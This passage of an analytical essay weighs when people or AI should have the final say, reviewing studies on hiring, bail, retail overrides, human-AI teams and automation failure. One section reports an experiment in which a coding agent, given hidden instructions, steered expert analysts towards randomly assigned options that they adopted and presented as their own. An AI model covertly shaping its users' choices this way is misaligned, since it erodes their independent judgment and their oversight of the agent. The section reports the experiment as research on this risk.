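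The reply is much weaker for the insurer's employee. The employee has no personal right to decide about someone else's back. The insurer gave them the job because it needed the work done, and it could give that job to software instead. If the software treats patients better by standards that patients and doctors accept, and they can challenge its answers, the objection holds. Authority can also pass to an agent if the person who holds it agrees, as when a traveller lets an agent choose and book a flight.

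### Authority as a reason to find things out

Authority also affects how hard people work, which gives an organisation a practical reason to leave some decisions with them. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give the final say to either a worker or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but a worker who gets to decide has more reason to make the effort to learn about the payoffs. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, also describes the concern that people may try less hard when AI has too much authority.

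Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's AI decides 88% of unusual requests correctly from the file alone. If the employee phones the surgeon for more details, the AI would get 94% right and the employee 91%. Letting the AI decide is therefore more accurate only if the employee still phones. If the employee stops phoning because their opinion no longer counts, accuracy falls to 88%, and the insurer does better to let the employee decide. In the model of Athey and her co-authors, an organisation may even choose a less reliable AI to keep its workers trying.

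The argument depends on authority being the best way to motivate people. If the insurer could pay employees for useful phone calls, or have the agent make the calls, it could get the 94%. The argument also depends on the employee having something to find out. Giving the employee the final say would not help on a routine request with a complete file.

### What people want to delegate

People's own wishes are another possible reason to reserve decisions. The most detailed recent survey of these wishes is by Wheeler and colleagues. Between April and July 2026, its 289 respondents each rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

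| Area | Average automation wanted (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%, with the rest in between. For mental health, 32% wanted AI to do none of it. On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

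The study has less direct evidence on who should have the final say. The researchers asked people who accepted some automation to describe in their own words how they would want AI to do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66% described help or collaboration, 48% described AI carrying out the task, and some described both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved approval, review or the final decision for the person. For example, one person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Others may have taken this for granted, since they were not asked about authority. Still, people expressed a wish to keep the final say less often than the paper's summary suggests.

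Trust in the AI was most strongly linked to wanting more automation. People also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Once the researchers accounted for these other factors, people's preferences did not clearly depend on how much the task affected the well-being of people they cared about. These preferences are therefore a poor guide to which decisions are consequential.

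The respondents' ratings are also not evidence that people make better decisions. Someone may want to manage their own savings because they enjoy it, even if they do it badly, or may hand their travel plans to an agent even if it books worse flights. The respondents rated imagined agents, and most already liked AI and used it often, so their views might change after an agent made a serious mistake.

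A preference can still matter when the decision is about the person's own life. If a patient wants to choose between surgery and physiotherapy, that is a reason to let them, even if an AI would choose better. The insurer's employee might be just as keen to keep deciding requests, but the patient bears the consequences, so the employee's wishes should carry little weight.

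## What people add or lose when they overrule algorithms

A person with the final say can override an algorithm's recommendation. Organisations allow this mainly because people may know something the algorithm does not. But people can also be mistaken or prejudiced, and a bad override looks much like a good one in the records. In studies of hiring, bail and retail, overrides made outcomes worse on average, with exceptions for some people and some kinds of case. Most of these studies used simple scoring tools that predate today's language models, so they are better evidence about people than about AI.

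### How often an override has to be right

In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right. An employee who overrides 100 recommendations at random will correct about 10 mistakes and make about 90 new ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, overrides help only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases the employee picks, so the employee would have to find more than 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes.

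Overruling an AI usefully gets harder as the AI improves. If it gets 960 of 1,000 requests right, there are only 40 mistakes to find. An employee who makes 100 overrides will do more harm than good even if they find all 40, because the other 60 will overturn correct decisions.

The threshold for overruling the AI changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose again that a wrong refusal does 10 units of harm and a wrong approval does 1. Overturning a refusal prevents 10 units of harm if the refusal was wrong and causes 1 if it was right, so it is worthwhile when the chance that the refusal was wrong is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Overturning an approval is worthwhile only when the chance that it was wrong is above about 91%. The insurer could therefore let employees overturn refusals fairly freely and ask for strong evidence before they overturn an approval. But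 an AI that already allows for these harms will refuse a request only when the chance that it is valid is below about 9%, so an employee still needs some information the AI lacked to improve on its decision.

### Hiring managers who departed from a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green (the best), yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

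The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. Turnover is expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. The test predicted how long workers would stay. Among those who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research digest of an earlier version of the paper, reports that testing raised the average stay by about 15%.

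After the test arrived, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. The managers who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made the most should have ended up with the best workers.

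Perhaps these managers accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions raised output.

A more serious weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. This may happen most often at unattractive workplaces, where workers would also leave sooner. Hoffman and colleagues ran further comparisons to limit this problem, but only an experiment could remove it. Their result also describes managers' exceptions as a whole, so some individual exceptions may have been wise.

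### The outcomes nobody sees

Studies of overrides have to deal with missing outcomes. A firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Similarly, when a bail judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this selection problem, as economists call it, makes it hard to compare judges with an algorithm, because the judges' past decisions determined which outcomes are in the data.

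In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 9 missed court or were arrested again. The judge jailed the other 10, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. If all 10 would have behaved well, the algorithm's rate is 9 in 80, or 11%. If none would have, it is 19 in 80, or 24%. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so we can't tell from the court's records which did better.

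The judge may have jailed the 10 for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would make the algorithm look better than it is.

Hoffman and his co-authors avoid this problem by comparing managers with each other, so they don't have to guess how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers studying bail have used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

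### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the American east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the recommendation and details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and notes from a court officer. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

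The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or get arrested for a new crime, either of which the researchers call misconduct. That makes bail a good test, because the judges and the algorithm are supposed to have the same goal. But a judge might still override the algorithm just to release more people than its designers wanted to. The researchers therefore compared the misconduct rate under each judge's decisions with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants, an approach that builds on work by Kleinberg and his co-authors.

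To estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm, the researchers needed outcomes for people the judges had jailed. Judges who worked comparable shifts received similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. A judge who released every defendant would leave no outcomes missing. The researchers therefore plotted misconduct among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, and 13.8% if it had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for other cut-offs in the algorithm's scores so that they could compare the algorithm with each judge.

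| Finding | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6 points |
| Judges who did worse than releasing the same share of people at random | 69% | 14 points |
| Extra misconduct among released defendants, compared with the algorithm | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

These results depend on the random assignment of judges. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. At least 87% of the judges still did worse. The comparison with random release is much less certain because its standard error is large.

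The estimates also imply that the judges jailed many of the wrong people. The defendants they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% the researchers estimate for all defendants. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because the judges released 83% of them. The estimates suggest that the city could have jailed the same number of people and had less misconduct if the judges had chosen different people to jail. Angelova and her co-authors put the reduction at about 300 offences a year.

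The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was apparently more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second. A judge who did one percentage point worse than another in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second. The better judges were also somewhat fairer in how they treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

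These judges would be hard to identify in advance. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and a past as a prosecutor did not predict who they were, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so overriding it less does not explain their success.

### Merchants and newer products

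A retailer can avoid the selection problem by running an experiment. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report on one at a chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software flagged parts that particular shops should stop stocking, and its merchants could overrule the software. For each of about 4,400 parts, the chain followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of shops and let the merchants decide in the rest. This random assignment let the researchers compare profits directly.

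The merchants' overrides reduced profits by 5.77% on average. The merchants did better than the software on parts whose sales were still growing, but worse on parts whose sales had levelled off or were falling. Their gain on a growing part was about three times their loss on one of the others, but there were too few growing parts to offset the losses.

The software probably did worse on new parts because it relied on past sales, which are a poor guide to demand for a part that has just started selling. A merchant might know that a popular car model is reaching the age when its brakes wear out. For an old part, the sales records already cover most of what the merchant knows, and a merchant who keeps it in stock may just be reluctant to let it go. A company in this position could let merchants overrule the software only on new products, which would keep the gains from their decisions and avoid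 most of the losses.

An insurer could look for cases where its employees may know something the AI doesn't. For example, the AI will have seen few results from a surgical technique that is only a year old, so an employee who has spoken to surgeons may know more about it. The employee is less likely to have an advantage with a common operation that thousands of patients have already had.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

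Hiring, bail and car parts are only three settings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers.

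Both reviews measure differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments with different scales.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means that an average result from a person with AI would beat about 70% of results from people alone. A loss of 0.35 means that it would beat only about 36% of results from whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI usually helps people, but an organisation would often get better results by letting either the person or the AI do the whole task.

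That second comparison is demanding because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a firm has to choose beforehand. When people and AI are about equally good, luck may decide which does better, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. The comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Both reviews include only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so even the update mostly covers models that companies have since replaced.

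The average also hides a large difference between tasks. In the 2024 review, combinations beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people alone were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, combinations fell 0.54 short of it. One of the experiments in the review shows both patterns, using the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
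|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who are poor at spotting fake hotel reviews have little idea when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, much like the overconfident fact-checkers who did worse than the AI when it was nearly certain. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble spotting fake reviews, and fewer will resemble identifying birds, which people did better than the AI.

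In the 2024 review, combinations also did worse when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) than when they created something such as a text or an image (+0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. In the 2026 update, results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task. These experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, but the finding fits with the gains from routing whole cases to either a person or the AI.

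The order in which people and AI work may also matter. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study of medical diagnosis in which the best results came when ChatGPT made a diagnosis and a doctor then gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first and ChatGPT second, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. Kahn also describes a study of beauty advertisements in which those made entirely by AI raised clicks by 19%, while those made by people and then edited by AI did worse than people's unedited work. That study did not test people editing AI's work, so it does not show whether the order that worked best in diagnosis would also work for advertisements.

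### Stronger models and the people who use them

If human-AI combinations lose most where AI is strongest, people should get less out of each new model than the model could achieve alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025). The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating suppliers' contracts and analysing the results of a business experiment. Each task paid $15, plus another $15 if an experienced professional graded the work at 5 or higher out of 7.

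Merali also gave the models the instructions for the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. The models completed these tasks without human help, and the same kind of expert graded the results.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI | 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Stronger models alone | 5 to above 6 |

When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation, but people working with the models got about 4.3 whichever model they had. People improved on the weaker models' work, but those with the strongest models handed in work well below what the models could produce alone.

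Readers of Merali's results doubted that the line was flat. One estimated by eye from the chart of average grades that people's grades rose by about 0.3 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Another pointed out that the line depended heavily on two unusual models, one with very high grades and one with very low ones. Merali replied that the points on the chart represented different numbers of people and that the calculation, unlike the chart, adjusted for some models having received harder tasks. Readers also asked for error bars, since a flat line can mean either no effect or too little data to detect one.

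Merali's trial is good evidence that people using AI did not keep pace with the models as the models got stronger, but weak evidence that the quality of people's work did not rise at all. The estimated slope for people with AI is −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.15 in the paper's appendix, so the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.33 to +0.27. The slope for the models alone is 0.51, so people's work may have improved perhaps half as fast as the models' own. It is unlikely to have improved as fast, because the gap between the two estimated slopes is about two and a half times its standard error.

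In another calculation, Merali found that grades on these tasks rose by about 0.4 points for each year of progress in the models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat line, because the calculation included the people without AI and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022. The rise may come mostly from the difference between having AI and not having it.

Merali writes that people "actively degrade" the work of the strongest models. They may, but the trial doesn't show anyone making a good answer worse. Some people may never have received a good answer, because they asked the chatbot about only part of the task, while the models working alone received all the instructions. A lack of financial incentive seems unlikely to explain the result, since submitting a 6-point answer unchanged would have doubled a person's pay. So people who did receive such answers probably didn't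 realize how good they were.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier trial with the same design, in which 300 professional translators did produce better work with better models. A tenfold increase in computation raised the grades of their translations by 0.18 standard deviations. A translator can check a draft sentence by sentence against the original, which may make a better draft easier to recognise. A consultant has nothing comparable to check a business recommendation against. The insurer's employee is more like the consultant in this respect, because a patient's file does not contain the right answer.

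### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

An override can improve on a recommendation only if the person knows something relevant that the algorithm lacks, but the bail study shows that extra information often does harm. When Angelova and her co-authors surveyed the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and too much to some facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly concluded that judges treat noise as signal.

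These contrasts are rough because the researchers could not measure each judge's performance precisely. They counted a judge among the better ones unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so some in the better group probably did worse too. The survey suggests what judges should look at, but it does not prove that looking at mental health or finances would make the other judges as good as the algorithm.

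The insurer could ask employees who want to override the AI to first write down what information it lacked. If an employee writes "The surgeon says the patient has already tried physiotherapy," someone can check that and later add it to the AI's information. Nobody can learn from a note like "This request feels wrong," even though it may occasionally be right.

The feedback people get on their decisions can also mislead them. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never about jailed ones who would have behaved. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk. This did not detectably reduce misconduct among those they released. The recruiters in the hiring study probably did not supervise the workers they hired, so they may have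 had little idea how long they stayed. An insurance employee who sees approved operations fail but does not see the results of refusals could learn to refuse too often.

But better feedback does not guarantee good overrides. The car-parts chain had sales figures for every part in every shop, and its merchants' overrides still lost money overall.

Incentives can change how often people override an algorithm without changing how well they do it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so public scrutiny apparently made the judges no better at choosing when to override the algorithm.

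Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not others. A recommendation of leniency raised the share of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If an insurer punishes employees for overrides that go wrong but forgives mistakes they make by following the AI, it will get fewer overrides, including fewer useful ones. People may defer even more when an AI agent has prepared the whole case.

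The better the model, the fewer mistakes are left for people to find. Suppose an insurer's employee overrides the AI on 50 of 1,000 requests and is right on 30 of them, for a net gain of 10 correct decisions. The insurer then installs a better AI that no longer makes half of the mistakes this employee used to catch. If the employee keeps overriding the same 50 requests, 15 of the overrides are right and 35 are wrong, for a net loss of 20. The employee's skill and information haven't changed, but the AI now has some of that information too. An organisation therefore has to retest its staff's overrides after each upgrade, just as it retests a routing rule.

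The car-parts chain's experiment is a good model for doing so. When the AI recommends approving an operation and the employee wants to refuse it, the insurer could approve a random 15% of these cases anyway. Six months later, it would ask all of the patients, approved and refused, how they were. Because chance would decide who was in each group, a difference between them would show how the employee's refusals affected patients, including those whose outcomes the insurer would otherwise never see. The insurer should not overrule an employee who wants to approve an operation that the AI would refuse, because that could leave a patient in pain for the sake of a test.

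## How automated preparation changes the person who decides

An insurance employee who spends 35 minutes collecting a patient's records learns about the patient along the way. If AI collects the records and writes a summary, the employee starts from that summary. Once preparation and coordination take no time, the number of ten-minute decisions the employee makes in an eight-hour day also rises from 8 to 48, with no other work in between.

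Studies of overrides show how well people decide, but not whether working with AI has changed how they decide. In one recent experiment, recruiters seem to have hired better after an AI did their interviewing, but in another, professional analysts usually took whichever side a coin flip had assigned to their AI agent.

### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose.

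The AI agent and the recruiters interviewed applicants using the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standard test of English and reasoning. A recruiter evaluated every interview, including those the AI agent conducted, along with the test scores, and decided whether to offer a job.

When the researchers asked the company's recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be worse and 48% expected fewer of its hires to stay.

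| Share of all applicants | Assigned to a recruiter | Assigned to AI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

Recruiters made more offers when AI did the interviewing, and it is unlikely that they simply lowered their standards. More offers alone don't prove better decisions, and recruiters did rate the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 compared with 1.90 out of 3), which could be a sign of leniency. But leniency should have brought in people who left sooner. For every 10,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still at work after a month, or about 78 for every 100 extra offers. When recruiters did the interviewing, only 53 of every 100 offers led to someone staying that long. *Voice AI in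 Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, also reports that the new workers were no less productive.

The AI probably gave recruiters more information, since its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in interviews by recruiters. Recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement, a sensible shortcut that explains some of the gap. In the later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the main advantage is consistency. When dozens of recruiters each ask questions in their own way, some of the apparent difference between two applicants comes from who interviewed them.

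Recruiters also weighed the evidence differently when the AI did the interview. Among applicants who came in person, an increase of one standard deviation in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points if the recruiter had done the interview, but by only 4.4 points if the AI had. The weight on the English test rose from 10.8 points to 13.6. Both changes were smaller once the researchers adjusted for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs. The recruiters seem to have trusted the AI's interviews less than their own and relied more on a test that the AI had no part in.

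They also took longer. Among people hired through remote interviews, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with an AI interviewer and 2.6 days with a recruiter, probably because someone who had not been in the interview had to review it. AI brought the interview forward by only a few hours, so the whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 with a recruiter, though that difference could be due to chance.

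In this study, recruiters who interviewed applicants also decided on their offers, but when the AI did the interview, the recruiter who decided had never spoken to the applicant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from separating the two jobs, which a company could also do by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

The experiment also covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. In 5% of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and in 7% the system failed. Jabarian cautions, in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, that today's voice AI probably suits structured roles that firms fill in large numbers. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

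### An AI agent with a side to argue

People who work with AI agents usually assume that the agent does the legwork while they make the important choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) introduces a test of that assumption, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 analysts trained in causal inference, or working out from data whether one thing caused another.

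Each analyst spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code on a problem from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative paid part of the cost of an advice service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity enough to offer it to everyone. The analysts had to make four decisions about method and then recommend expanding the service or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

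| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Way of comparing farms | Changes over time | Levels of output, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By how much it produces |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

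A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

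On the four decisions about method, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Before the results were in, the researchers had registered four effects they would measure:

| Effect of the agent's lean | Size, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four decisions about method | +72 | below 0.001 |
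| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that contradicted the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after having taken one | +53 | below 0.001 |

Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 points. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the agent's lean had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The effects on the final recommendation and on contradicting one's own estimate could therefore be chance. They could also be real, with the trial too small to confirm them, since each analyst made four decisions about method but only one recommendation.

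The agent may still have influenced the recommendations through the earlier steps. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations knowing only which way the agent leaned on the four decisions about method. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and with 50 recommendations some of the improvement could be luck. But the result is plausible, because choosing what to measure and which farms to count gives someone a good deal of control over the answer.

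When analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, adds that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

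These findings don't show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were reasonable by design and someone with no strong view can sensibly accept a colleague's suggestion. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, so it often didn't have to change the analyst's mind. But when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

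Most of the analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way, so they cannot have learned which option was better from the quality of the arguments. Their choices count as deference whether the agent convinced them or they just went along with it, even though being persuaded by a good argument is usually no cause for concern.

An AI agent can favor certain options even when nobody has assigned it a side. KIberblick reports that one such agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If three analysts use the same agent, a manager who asks them for independent opinions could therefore get the agent's choices three times, reworded by each analyst.

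The 86% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agent to take a side and argue for it. They also used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

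The agent was also useful. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the analysts in both groups were similar, working without the agent would have avoided its influence but led to many more serious errors.

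### Gathering facts and recommending an action

The interviewing agent only collected answers, and the person who decided seems to have done better, while the coding agent argued for an option that the person then adopted. This contrast suggests but does not prove that AI can safely gather information and that the trouble begins when it recommends something.

The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. The recruiters had a separate test score to check against, while the analysts had only the agent. Jabarian and Henkel measured whether hires stayed, which partly reflects the quality of the decision, while Herdağdelen and colleagues measured whether people agreed with the agent on questions that had no right answer. And because every applicant in the AI group faced the same kind of agent, the hiring experiment couldn't have detected the kind of influence Anthropic found.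 To detect it, the researchers would have had to make the agent ask a random subset of applicants friendlier questions and see whether the recruiters' offers changed.

The analysts' results also don't fit this dividing line well. The analysts followed the agent most on what to measure and how to compare farms, which are part of the analysis that comes before choosing an action. The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was much smaller and may have been zero. So an agent can shape a decision while doing what looks like preparation.

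The insurer's summaries could work the same way. Suppose a patient has had less pain since starting physiotherapy but still can't work. The operation looks unnecessary if an agent summarises progress by pain scores, and overdue if it uses ability to work. Both summaries are accurate, and neither contains a recommendation.

The interview guide may be what protected the recruiters. The company had decided in advance what to ask and in what order, so the agent had few choices to make. An insurer could copy this by having its medical staff decide which measures every summary must include. For questions not settled in advance, such as whether an old injury is relevant, the employee would need to know that the agent made a choice and what the alternative was.

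### What happens when the automation fails

Long before language models, researchers looked for the point at which automation starts to harm its users. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and running an industrial process. Automation counted as higher if it did more within one of the four stages of a decision or extended to a later stage.

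The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if an outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
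| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve results during normal operation and worsen them after a breakdown. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%.

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, with a tau of +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose each action themselves keep track of the situation, which helps when they suddenly have to do everything. This is the main evidence for treating analysis and action differently. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same research team ran both, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than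 it looks.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial plants, raise a broader objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They point out that most of the 18 experiments used students doing laboratory tasks they had learned in a few hours. The pattern mostly disappeared when they looked only at the experiments with other participants and added their own, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Automation improved normal performance in one of these five experiments, worsened it in another and showed no effect in the other three. In the nuclear plant experiment, operators with more automation were more aware of what was going on.

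The objection is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to skilled work. It is weaker as evidence that skilled workers escape the trade-off, because only one of the five experiments measured performance after the automation failed. That experiment found no effect, but the ranking method records "no effect" for any difference that isn't statistically significant, which is common in small experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens and colleagues, 2020) similarly replies that the nuclear plant experiment did not properly test the trade-off.

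Office automation can also fail without stopping. In the nine experiments on breakdowns, the automation stopped and people had to take over. If the insurer's agent crashes, the employee knows to open the records, but if it leaves out a scan and still writes a fluent summary, the employee has no sign that they need to take over.

### Losing attention and losing skill

A person can miss an error like that because they have stopped looking carefully or because they no longer know what to look for. A firm needs to know which problem it has, because attention can recover by the next morning, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

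The best-known evidence on attention comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with a good but imperfect AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one, because they made less effort. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the AI's preferred candidate automatically.

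These recruiters received recommendations, while those in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment received interviews to evaluate and took longer over them. The comparison is loose because the jobs and the AI were different, but it fits the idea that people keep making an effort when the AI leaves part of the problem for them to solve.

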